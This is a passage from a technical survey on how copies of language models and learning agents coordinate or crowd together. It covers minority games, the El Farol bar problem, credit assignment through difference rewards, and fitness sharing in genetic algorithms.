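Telling a model who its partner is has little effect on how often the two agree. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy, the models reasoned about randomizing more often, but agreement under the reward for differing fell by only 2 percentage points. Telling them that they faced another person raised agreement by about 1 point.

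Higher temperatures helped more. In the ten models that produced intelligible answers at both the highest and lowest temperatures they allowed, copies agreed less at the highest setting and more at the lowest. People were still better than the models at giving different answers, whatever the temperature. A high temperature also made copies worse at matching each other's answers when they were rewarded for matching, so no single setting suits both tasks.

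Ballestero and colleagues also gave each copy a persona, with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of the human participants. The personas reduced agreement between copies of one model, though not to the human level. They didn't help different models avoid each other's answers.

When asked for 100 cities, nearly all the models could list 98 or more valid ones, and most did almost as well in the other large categories, so a shortage of answers does not explain why copies gave the same one. When the researchers then asked each model to pick one entry at random from its own list, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were simply trying to differ. Uniform random choices from lists of this length would agree about 2% of the time, averaged over the 12 categories, so the models still favoured some entries.

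When one copy picked from a list and the other simply tried to differ, they agreed 4% of the time, the same rate as people. Giving the copies different methods therefore worked better than giving both the better method, but someone has to decide which copy uses which.

A label can settle that, as in the ball-collecting tests by Yuan and colleagues. When they gave the copies identical descriptions at a temperature of 0, the copies completed only 0.7% of tasks that required different targets, even with the prompt that had worked well with labels.

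Copies of a model without labels or messages need randomness to coordinate, as *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) also notes, but the randomness can come from outside the model. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), 81 copies on a grid could each choose to roll a die to decide their next move. Over repeated moves, the conflicts between them disappeared and they stopped rolling. For a one-off question such as naming a city, a program could pick at random from the model's list, so that the model's favourites would not be chosen more often.

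Using different models is another simple way to reduce agreement. In tests by Ballestero and colleagues, this change alone reduced agreement to 8%, and agreement fell to 3% when both models also picked at random from lists.

But different models can still give similar answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of various categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses, compared with 36% of people's. Those models had no reason to avoid one another's answers, so they might have differed more if rewarded for it. Even so, Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of models that agreed more often without a reward also tended to agree more often when rewarded for differing. A sponsor could therefore test models on ordinary questions first and combine those that agree least.

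## Language models in the minority game

When copies of a model play a game repeatedly, they can use past results to spread out, but they may all react the same way and crowd together again. Researchers began studying this problem with simple programs in the 1990s.

### From a crowded bar to a game

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They decide independently and know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and otherwise stays at home.

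If all 100 people share the same forecast of how crowded the bar will be, their response makes it wrong. They all go if they expect a quiet evening, and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

Arthur simulated 100 agents and gave each a random selection of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each agent followed whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use forecast a crowd, but which rules did so kept changing.

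This result requires agents with different rules. If all the agents had the same rules and the same attendance record, they would make the same forecast, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week. Arthur leaves this inference to the reader.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) turned the bar problem into the minority game. In each round, an odd number of agents simultaneously choose one of two sides, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point.

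Under an equal split, an agent's reward shrinks gradually as more agents share it, but in the minority game it drops to zero once the agent's side becomes the majority. With 101 agents, 50 agents on one side win a point each, but if one more joins them, all 51 get nothing. A side is correct only by being the smaller one, so agents have no belief to misreport. Minority rewards for voters have a similar cutoff but go only to correct votes. The group earns most when the two sides are nearly equal, because then almost half the agents win.

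Challet and Zhang also tried a reward closer to the equal split. If *x* of the *N* agents win, each winner gets *N*/*x* − 2 points, rounded to the nearest whole number. The *N*/*x* term is what a winner would collect from a betting pool with no deduction. With 1,001 agents, rounding means that winners get points only if there are 400 or fewer of them. Under this reward, the agents divided less evenly, and in the most common outcomes only a small minority won.

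### When adaptive agents beat coin-flippers

Agents in the minority game see only which side won in each of the last *m* rounds, so there are 2ᵐ possible histories, or eight if *m* is 3. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history. Before the game, each agent draws a few tables at random, usually two. In each round it uses the table that would have won most often so far.

Volatility measures how unevenly the agents divide. Each agent on one side counts as +1 and each agent on the other as −1. Volatility, as used here, is the variance of the sum of these values over many rounds, divided by the number of agents. It equals 1 if every agent chooses its side by tossing a coin. The lowest possible value is 1/*N*, reached when the sides always differ by one agent and take turns winning.

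*Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (Savit, Manuca and Riolo) found that volatility depends almost entirely on the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents, 2ᵐ/*N*. When this ratio is very small, volatility is far above 1. As the ratio grows, volatility falls below 1, reaches a minimum and then rises back towards 1.

The ratio at the minimum is called critical because the game behaves differently on either side of it. The last *m* winning sides contain information about which side will win next only when the ratio is above this value. Savit and colleagues first put the critical ratio near 0.5, and Moro gives the same figure in *The Minority Game*. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) reports later calculations that give 0.3374 for agents with two strategies. Each extra strategy per agent raises the critical ratio by about 0.5.

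Simple agents therefore beat coin-flippers around the critical ratio and somewhat below it. *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game* puts the ratio at which they start losing at about 0.2. In simulations by Savit and colleagues, 101 agents that remembered five rounds had a ratio of 0.32, slightly below the critical value, and still did better than coin-flippers.

When the ratio is very small, many agents have similar strategies, and Savit and colleagues explain how this produces crowds. The first time a particular history comes up, the agents divide roughly evenly. Suppose side A wins. Every strategy that chooses A after that history gains a point, so the next time the history comes up, agents with such a strategy tend to use it. If each agent has two random strategies, about 75% of agents have at least one that chooses A, so they crowd onto A and B wins. The strategies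 that choose B then gain a point, which cancels the difference, and the cycle starts again.

With a very large ratio, there are too many histories for the agents to learn from, and they behave much like coin-flippers.

Challet and Zhang also tested copying, by replacing the least successful agent at intervals with a copy of the most successful one. When they changed one of the copy's strategies at random, the population gradually learned to divide more evenly. Exact copies eventually took over the population and divided very unevenly. They could make different choices, because each new copy started with its strategies' scores at zero, but they still made the same choice too often.

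Another of their experiments mixed agents with memories of one to ten rounds. Those with longer memories won more often, but the benefit levelled off at about six rounds. This raises the question of how many agents can have a better memory or language model before they start to crowd each other out.

### How many copies of a better model can profit

*Crowded at the Frontier* derives an answer for a minority game between two language models. After a given history, each of the weaker model's agents chooses one side, say A, with probability 1/2 + *e*, where *e* is small and measures how predictable these agents are. Each of the stronger model's agents detects this bias and chooses B with probability *q*, which measures how reliable the agent is.

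Now find the expected difference between the sides. A weaker agent adds (1/2 + *e*) − (1/2 − *e*) = 2*e* to A's lead on average. A stronger agent adds *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 to B's. If the stronger agents make up a share *f* of the population, the two sides balance when

(1 − *f*) × 2*e* = *f* × (2*q* − 1),

which gives the threshold share

*f*\* = 2*e*/(2*e* + 2*q* − 1).

For example, suppose there are about 100 agents, *e* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8. The threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. On average, 45 of the 75 weaker agents choose A and 30 choose B, while 5 of the 25 stronger agents choose A and 20 choose B, so each side has 50. With fewer stronger agents, B is usually the smaller side and most of the stronger agents win. The threshold is lower for a more reliable model. If *q* were 1, it would be about 17%.

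Above the threshold, the outcome depends on how the stronger agents treat one another. If they herd, meaning they all keep following the same rule, they make B the larger side and lose. In a large population where each win earns a point and each loss deducts one, their advantage over the weaker agents changes from +0.8 to −0.8 in this example.

The stronger agents could instead share the smaller side. If half of 100 agents are the stronger kind, the 50 weaker ones put 30 on A and 20 on B. Almost 30 stronger agents can join B before it becomes the larger side, and the remaining 20 or so lose on A. The stronger agents then earn about 0.2 each on average and the weaker ones lose 0.2, an advantage of 0.4. None of the stronger agents on A could gain by moving to B, because that would make B the larger side. Deciding who stays on A is difficult. Above the threshold, the stronger agents' best possible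 reward no longer depends on *q*, so a better model doesn't help them.

### Eleven Gemini agents

The experiment in *Crowded at the Frontier* had 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, an agent's prompt contained the rules, the last three winning sides, its own last three choices and results, and its total score, but not which models the others ran. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50.

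A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. Most agents lose in every round, so even perfect coordination gives an average reward of −0.09. Eleven agents choosing by coin flip would average −0.25. The table gives the average rewards and the advantage Pro would have if its copies herded or shared. The advantages were calculated from unrounded rewards.

| Copies of Pro | Pro's reward | Flash-Lite's reward | Pro's advantage | Prediction if Pro herds | Prediction if Pro shares |
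|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – | – | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | – | – | – |

All the results are close to the herding prediction. A single copy of Pro did better than the Flash-Lite agents, two or three copies had no advantage, and six did much worse.

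The observed threshold is also close to the formula's prediction. The researchers estimated *e* at 0.039 from games with only Flash-Lite, and *q* at 0.737 from games with one copy of Pro. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 14%, or about one and a half agents out of 11. In the games, Pro's advantage fell to roughly zero at a share of 13%. This match is weaker support than it looks, because with so little data the predicted threshold could be anywhere from 7% to 25%.

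Pro's copies lost because they acted alike. The correlation between two Pro copies' choices was 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed games, compared with almost zero for Flash-Lite. The Flash-Lite agents were also copies of one model, so sharing a model isn't enough to cause herding. Flash-Lite's choices after a given history were close to random, whereas Pro's were more consistent. Volatility was 1.00 in a group of 11 Flash-Lite agents, the same as for coin-flippers, and 2.59 in a group of 11 Pro copies.

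Whether Pro predicted the other agents well is less clear. Its choices went against Flash-Lite's lean 54% of the time, compared with 60% under the herding model and 50% by chance. If six of the 11 agents follow the same rule, they will usually be on the larger side, whatever the rule is. The researchers calculated that a rule unrelated to Flash-Lite's behaviour would give six copies an advantage of −0.28, which is also close to the measured −0.33.

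The experiment used only one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs for each combination. The advantage of +0.11 for a single copy has a standard error of 0.13, so it could be due to chance. The loss with six copies comes from two runs, which gave −0.25 and −0.41. Pro and Flash-Lite also differ in more than ability. Testing the same numbers of copies of a mid-ability model would help show whether the loss comes from having a stronger model or from several agents sharing a consistent model.

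### Giving each agent a random number

Agents that herd could avoid some of their losses by making some choices with a coin toss. In the example with 100 agents, half of them stronger, the weaker agents give A an average lead of 10 and the stronger ones give B a lead of 30. The stronger agents would have to replace just over two-thirds of their choices with coin tosses to bring B's lead below 10. For six copies of Pro among 11 agents, the same formula gives about 86%. The right amount of randomness therefore rises with the number of copies, and a single copy would only lose its advantage by tossing coins.

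To test this, *Crowded at the Frontier* repeated the games with a line in the prompt that gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between copies of Pro fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two copies and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed with three. Pro still had no clear advantage with two, three or six copies. With six, its disadvantage shrank from −0.33 to −0.24, but the −0.24 comes from a single run. The lone copy's advantage disappeared, falling from +0.11 to −0.04.

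The agents mostly didn't use the number to randomize their choices. They could have done so by choosing A exactly when it was below one half. Pro's choices matched that rule 58% of the time, as expected if it followed the number in about a sixth of its choices and ignored it in the rest. Flash-Lite's matched 52% of the time, although it mentioned the number in 88% of its explanations.

Even so, groups of only Flash-Lite did better with the numbers. Their volatility fell from 1.00 to 0.67 and their average reward rose from −0.26 to −0.21. Tossing coins can't bring volatility below 1, so if the difference isn't chance, something else must have changed in how they played. Both models received the numbers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect on Pro.

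### Language models at the bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put language models in a version of Arthur's bar problem about sharing electricity or computing power. Three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit from a system that can supply only one or two. Agents that request a unit win if total requests stay within the limit, and agents that hold back win if they don't.

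Mori and Johnson compare the models with calibrated random agents, which make a request with probability equal to the limit divided by the number of agents. With four agents and a limit of two, each random agent makes a request half the time. Three or four of them do so in 31.25% of rounds, overloading the system. Small models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%.

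The comparison between small and large models is unreliable because the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts assigned and in how the researchers added randomness. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Mori and Johnson sort the agents into three types, and 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models belong to the most successful type. Agents of that type took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent in those runs must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

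Personalities made a large difference. The table shows how often three agents with the same personality overloaded a system with a limit of one.

| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Calibrated random | 25.9% |
| Coin-flippers | 50% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Contrarian agents, whose prompt told them to do the opposite of most people, still overloaded the system more often than coin-flippers did.

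Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning. They show that if each pair of agents has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total number of requests is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent agents. The formula fits the Gemini experiment, where the 11 copies of Pro had a correlation of 0.16. This gives 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, and the measured volatility was 2.59. Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. With 101 agents, the same correlation would give a volatility of 17.

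This explanation fits Mori and Johnson's own results less well. In the runs with a shared personality, the agents made too many requests, but their choices were no more correlated from round to round than the coin-flippers' were. Three independent agents that each made a request 80% of the time would overload the system in about 90% of rounds, much as the optimists did. Randomness alone wouldn't fix this, because the agents also need to make requests at the right average rate.

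Calibrated random agents are also a demanding standard when the limit is one, because they are designed to match demand to supply, whereas the language models were prompted to win as often as possible. Three independent agents with a limit of one produce the most winners if each requests half the time, which causes an overload in 50% of rounds. With four agents and a limit of two, requesting half the time both matches demand to supply and produces the most winners, so this objection doesn't apply to the comparison between small and large models.

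### Agents that move through space

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) report a more even outcome in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*. They placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random on a grid with a bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, send a message to nearby agents and write itself a short memory. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The prompt described this situation but gave the agents no task or reward.

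In all ten runs, attendance rose to the limit and settled slightly above it. Agents inside the bar chose to stay 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for others.

These copies had different positions, messages and memories, so they had reasons to behave differently. They also needed many steps to enter or leave, which prevented all 20 from switching at once, as they could in the original problem. Both features make the task easier than the minority game. Since the agents earned nothing, the experiment can't show how they would respond to a reward for avoiding the crowd.

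Takata and colleagues also think the agents outside followed a sensible strategy, because they stayed put 39.0% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded. But those agents couldn't observe the crowd or receive messages from inside. The bar filled up late in each run, and by then the agents still outside may have settled into groups waiting there.

### Letting agents watch one another

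In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested whether seeing what others did helps agents avoid one another. They used ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, over 20 rounds. Going to the bar earned an agent 10 if fewer than seven went and −2 otherwise, while staying at home earned 1. All the agents knew the previous round's attendance. The researchers then added links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices.

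More links made the group worse off. Its total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 without links and 125 when every agent could see every other. The group would have earned about 128 if everyone had always stayed at home, 510 if everyone had tossed a coin, and 821 if exactly six had gone each time. The agents therefore coordinated badly even without links.

In the records, agents in this game tended to move away from the choices that the agents they watched had just made. This helps if only a few agents do it. But when ten copies see much the same choices and all try to avoid them, they can end up together on the other side. In three other games, where the group gained from agreeing or from sharing a discovery, extra links helped or made little difference.

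The arrangement of the links also affected the group's performance. With 40 links, the group did worst when the agents formed two tight clusters joined by a single link, and best when a few agents had many more links than the rest. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settles into its own bad pattern because it sees too little of the other, but the experiment can't confirm this because the arrangements differed in several ways. The experiment also used only one model, and the prompt told agents that going to the bar was usually the better choice.

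## Dividing a team's reward among learning agents

The language models in the minority game read the rules and then chose. Reinforcement learning agents instead try actions, receive rewards and gradually shift towards the actions that earned more. When several such agents form a team, the designer often sees only one result, such as the total value of everything the team found. The designer then has to turn that result into a reward for each agent, which is called the credit-assignment problem.

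### Three agents and two findings

Suppose Agents 1 and 2 both find A, worth 3, and Agent 3 finds B, worth 2, so the team's coverage is 5. Each agent's contribution can be measured by adding the agents one at a time and recording how much coverage rises. The order matters for Agents 1 and 2, because whichever joins first adds 3 and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value, a standard measure in game theory, is an agent's average contribution over all possible orders.

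| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The averages match the equal-split rewards. In general, if *k* agents find something worth *v*, each comes before the other finders in 1/*k* of the orders, so its average contribution is *v*/*k*. Coverage is a sum over findings, so an agent with several findings gets the sum of its shares.

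The difference reward is the team's result with the agent minus the result without it, which is what the agent adds when it joins last. Without Agent 1, the team still has both findings, so Agent 1 receives 5 − 5 = 0. The same is true of Agent 2. Without Agent 3, coverage falls from 5 to 3, so Agent 3 receives 2. The difference reward is therefore the same as the exclusive reward, which gives a sole finder the full value and everyone else nothing.

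Paccagnan and Marden give formulas that also cover cases where one agent may not be enough. If *k* agents on a target worth *v* produce *v* × *w*(*k*) on average, an equal share is *v* × *w*(*k*)/*k* and the difference reward is *v* × (*w*(*k*) − *w*(*k* − 1)). For coverage, *w*(*k*) is 1 for any *k* above zero, and the formulas reduce to the two rules above. If each agent succeeds half the time, *w*(1) is 0.5 and *w*(2) is 0.75. Two agents on a target worth 10 then receive 3.75 each under the equal share and 2.50 each under the difference reward, the same amounts as the two researchers who chose the same project.

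The equal split is itself a difference reward, but for a team whose result is the potential Φ instead of coverage, because Φ falls by an agent's equal share when that agent leaves. A second finder adds half as much to Φ as the first, although it adds nothing to coverage. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) shows that the two rules are closely related in a much wider class of games.

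The designer could also reward every agent with the team's whole result, here 5 each. This team reward differs from the difference reward only by the result without the agent, which the agent's own choice can't change. The two therefore have the same equilibria, and the same guarantee of half the best coverage when agents have different options. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that raising this guarantee to about 63% means that even the best equilibrium reaches only 63% in some cases. Any rule of the form *v* × *f*(*k*) that always keeps the best arrangement stable can guarantee at most half. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid this trade-off by giving agents one more piece of information, roughly the largest value that nobody has covered.

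### A bar with seven nights

Even if the team reward and the difference reward have the same equilibria, the choice between them matters a great deal when agents have to learn. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared both with an equal division in a version of the bar problem with seven nights.

Each week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights. A night with *x* visitors was worth *x* × e^(−*x*/6) to the group, which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and falls to almost nothing in a large crowd. Six visitors on every night would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the total. Each agent kept an estimate of what it would earn on each night, and after each week it moved the estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it received. It chose its next night at random but favoured nights with high estimates,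 and the randomness declined over time.

The table shows typical outcomes after 2,000 weeks.

| Each agent's reward | Attendance | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's value | About even across the seven nights | 3.25 |
| Value of all seven nights (team reward) | In between | 6.01 |
| Its night's value, minus what that value would be without the agent | 6 on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

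The best possible value is about 13.2, which the group reaches by overcrowding one night so that the other six are not overcrowded. Under equal division, each visitor on a night with *x* visitors receives e^(−*x*/6), which is always higher on a less crowded night. Agents therefore leave the more crowded nights until about 24 attend each one, and all seven are overcrowded. The guarantee that an equal split achieves at least half of the best coverage doesn't apply here, because redundant visitors reduce the total value, while redundant searchers leave coverage unchanged.

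The difference reward makes an even spread unstable. With 24 agents on every night, each receives −0.058, because its night would be worth more without it. An agent that moved to another night would raise the attendance there to 25 and receive −0.052. The more crowded a night is, the less harm another visitor does, so one night keeps filling up. Once that night has 132 visitors, each receives almost exactly 0. An agent that left to join a night with six visitors would receive about −0.03, so it stays.

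Agents with the team reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. The 6.01 in the table was measured before they had finished learning. The team reward varies with the choices of 167 other agents, so an agent can barely detect the effect of its own choice. The difference reward removes most of that noise by subtracting the result the team would have had without the agent. To calculate it, an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

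In a second version, only one night had any value, so every agent with an equal share had a reason to attend it, and their combined attendance ruined it. The team reward again led to the best arrangement, this time after 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward took.

It would be hard to persuade people to accept an arrangement that sends 132 of 168 agents to a worthless evening. But designers of software agents can set the agents' goals outright, as Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer point out in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They also warn that the difference reward is certain to serve the team only if one agent's choices don't influence what the others do later. In the bar problem, agents influence one another only indirectly, through what they learn, and the result was still near-optimal.

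### What to subtract

The designer can subtract from an agent's reward anything that the agent's choice doesn't affect without changing the equilibria. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer tested three options with 60 agents that each chose one of seven sets of nights. They subtracted the group's result with the agent absent, present every night, or replaced by a fractional visitor spread evenly over the nights. The fractional visitor worked best, giving good results however many nights each agent attended, and it was the least sensitive to how randomly the agents chose. The original version, with the agent absent, did slightly worse when agents attended many nights, and the team reward did much worse.

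In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer explain that the ideal amount to subtract is the group's average result over the agent's possible choices. That average depends on how often the agent makes each choice, and those frequencies change when the reward changes, so the evenly spread visitor is a practical substitute.

In the bar example, a formula immediately gives what the result would have been without a given agent, but no such formula exists for a team of language models writing a program together. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that credit for individual contributions would stop agents from free-riding on their teammates, but that computing it by rerunning the team takes too much computation for long texts. It instead uses comparisons that need less computation, many of them from the same run.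 *The Trace Is the State* (2026) does use reruns. It keeps everything before a decision fixed, continues each alternative to the final result and compares the results.

According to the same paper, *COSAC* needs no extra runs because it fits a model that adds up a separate term for each agent's contribution. Such a model misses the cases where agents gain by differing. For example, if two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the team succeeds only when their choices differ, neither choice has any value by itself. *COSAC* (2026) therefore includes such a game to test whether adding terms for pairs of agents captures what the separate terms miss.

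### When a team gains from differences

None of these rewards will make agents specialize usefully unless the team's goal calls for specialization. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work out which goals call for it in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* All their agents receive the team reward, so the paper is about what the team should achieve rather than how to divide the credit.

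In their model, *N* agents each divide one unit of effort among *M* tasks. A function *T* turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and a function *U* combines the scores into the team's result:

*R* = *U*(*T*(efforts on task 1), …, *T*(efforts on task *M*)).

The heterogeneity gain is the highest *R* the agents can reach when they may divide their effort differently from one another, minus the highest they can reach when they all divide it the same way.

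Whether there is a gain depends on how *T* changes when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. If concentrating the effort never raises a task's score, the gain is zero. If it always raises the score, and *U* rises with every task's score, the gain is positive unless the best identical plans all put everyone on a single task. To prove the positive case, Amir and colleagues start from the best identical plan, keep the total effort on each task the same, and assign it to as few agents as possible. No task's score falls and at least one rises, so the team's result rises.

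Suppose there are two agents and two tasks, *T* adds the squares of the efforts, and *U* adds the square roots of the scores. If both agents split their effort evenly, each task scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and *R* is about 1.41. If both work only on the first task, it scores 2 and *R* is also about 1.41. If each agent works on a different task, both tasks score 1 and *R* is 2, a gain of 0.59. But if *U* added the scores themselves, two agents on one task would also produce 2, and the gain would vanish. So differences between agents raise *R* most when concentrated effort helps each task and the team also benefits from spreading its success over many tasks.

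Coverage of equally valuable findings fits this pattern. A task's score is the highest effort any agent puts into it, because one agent is enough to make the finding, and the team's result is the average score across tasks. If each agent must choose one task, the gain is (min(*M*, *N*) − 1)/*M*. The table shows the gain for this and other goals with four agents and four tasks.

| Team's result | Task score: lowest effort | Task score: average effort | Task score: highest effort |
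|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest task score | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average task score | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (coverage) |
| Highest task score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amir and colleagues then trained one team whose agents had separate neural networks and another whose agents shared a single network. After 12 million steps, the difference between the teams matched every figure in the table. The coverage gap of 0.75 means the agents with a shared network all chose the same task. But the theory leaves out identical agents that randomize. Four copies that each picked a task at random would cover 68% of the tasks on average, reducing the gain from separate networks to about 0.32.

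The same objectives favoured separate networks in simulations with moving agents. In one, two agents navigated to two goals, and the team's result was the score of the goal they served worse. Agents with separate networks took one goal each, whereas those with a shared network both headed for the midpoint. Letting the agents with the shared network sense each other gave them something to respond to differently, so they separated too, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared.

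Separate networks do worse than a shared one when a team has to act alike. In a test with eight agents and eight tasks, the team earned a reward only if every agent chose the same task. The separate networks scored on average 0.75 lower, out of a maximum of 1, than the shared network. Amir and colleagues expect longer training to close that gap.

### Taking turns

When there is only one prize, separate roles mean that the same agent always gets it. Agents can take turns instead. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested turn-taking in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*. Two to ten agents repeatedly raced for a jar of honey worth 100 and could see one another approach it. An agent that arrived alone received 100. If all *n* agents arrived together, they received nothing. If several but not all arrived together, each of those received 100/*n*.

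With two agents, every collision involves both of them, so this rule is the exclusive reward. Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran the game with an equal split. The agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. Two measures of turn-taking, both equal to 1 for a perfect rotation, gave these results for two agents:

| Two agents | Regularity and balance of wins | Turn-taking within short runs of rounds |
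|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.755 | 0.486 |
| Learners, collisions pay nothing | 0.606 | 0.315 |
| Learners, equal split | 0.325 | 0.230 |

The equal split made turn-taking worse, and a simplified single round shows why. Under the equal split, an agent that goes for the jar receives 50 if the other goes too and 100 if it doesn't, while an agent that holds back receives nothing, so going is always better. Two agents that always collide each average 50 per round, the same as if they took turns, so they gain nothing by learning to alternate. If agents that collide receive nothing, an agent loses nothing by holding back when the other goes, and alternating raises both agents' average from 0 to 50.

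In larger groups the choice of rule mattered much less, because most collisions didn't involve everyone. The second measure was 9.8% lower under the equal split with three agents, 0.2% lower with eight and practically the same with ten. (Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe all the differences from three agents upwards as 1–2%, which doesn't fit the first of these figures.)

Learners took turns less well than random players at every group size. On the first measure, under the original rule, three learners scored 0.195 and three random players 0.633. With ten agents, the scores were 0.014 and 0.187. A conventional comparison of total rewards would not have shown this, because groups of three or more learners ended up with nearly equal totals. Papadopoulos and colleagues show that the score for five learners is about what one would expect if three or four of them had stopped winning alone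 for the last 90–95% of the run.

The study describes the two-agent result as a monopoly. This description can only apply to the later part of the run, because an agent that won every round would bring the first measure close to 0. Large groups did better when the agents remembered who won the previous round, but ten such learners still scored 0.162, slightly below random play. The study used one simple learning method, and better learners might do better.

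### Drifting apart or switching together

Whether learners separate depends on whether small differences between them can grow. In the game with findings worth 3 and 2 under the equal split, identical agents are in equilibrium when each picks A 80% of the time. If the other agent picks A with probability *q*, A's expected reward is 2 − 2.5*q* higher than B's. Suppose each agent uses multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that here multiplies its odds of picking A by e^(*s* × (2 − 2.5*q*)) after every round, where *s* is the step size.

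Suppose two independent learners start by picking A 81% and 79% of the time, with a step size of 1. A is slightly less crowded for the first learner, so it picks A more often, which makes A less attractive to the second. The gap between them grows by about 40% per round at first. After 20 rounds, the first learner picks A more than 99.9% of the time and the second less than 1%. Nobody assigned these roles, and swapping the starting points would have reversed them.

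Two copies that share their parameters always pick A with the same probability, so no difference between them can grow. If they start at 50%, they settle at 80% with a step size of 1. With a step size of 6, they overshoot and end up alternating between about 94% and about 66%, because both shift away from A after picking it too often and back toward it after picking it too rarely. Independent learners that start exactly alike and respond to the same average payoffs would do the same.

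With more agents, the movements can become irregular. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) finds convergence, cycles and chaos under rules of this kind. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) reports that a fixed step size typically leads to chaos once the population is large enough. Earlier researchers had stabilized all games with two players and two options by letting agents adjust their step sizes, but this doesn't reliably work in large populations. These results concern games such as traffic, where each additional driver adds to the congestion. When agents split a fixed reward, adding agents also makes every share smaller, so the agents react less strongly. In the game with findings worth 3 and 2, a hundred copies would remain stable with a step size of up to about 40, compared with 5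 for two copies.

One remedy is to take smaller steps. Another is to let agents revise their choices one at a time, and Paccagnan and Marden note that this also works when the agent is picked at random each time. Copies that share one set of parameters can't revise one at a time, because every update changes all of them at once.

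## Training one language model to find several solutions

When a single language model makes several attempts at a problem, the attempts can crowd onto the same strategy, as a team of separate learners can, and repeated attempts add little. All the attempts come from the same parameters, so training can only change the probability of each strategy for all of them at once, as with the identical searchers in the dispersal game.

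### Sharing a reward within a population

Programmers ran into this problem with genetic algorithms long before language models. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each a score called its fitness, and builds the next generation mainly from the high scorers. The population tends to converge on a single solution, even when several good ones exist.

Goldberg and Richardson (1987), in *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization*, developed fitness sharing, which divides each candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates in the population. The count is weighted by similarity, from almost one for a near-identical candidate to zero for any candidate beyond a set distance. A solution with twice the fitness can then support twice as many candidates. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*,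 used a test problem with five good solutions whose fitness ranged from 1 down to 0.25. Dividing 100 candidates among these solutions in proportion to fitness would put about 29 on the best and 7 on the worst.

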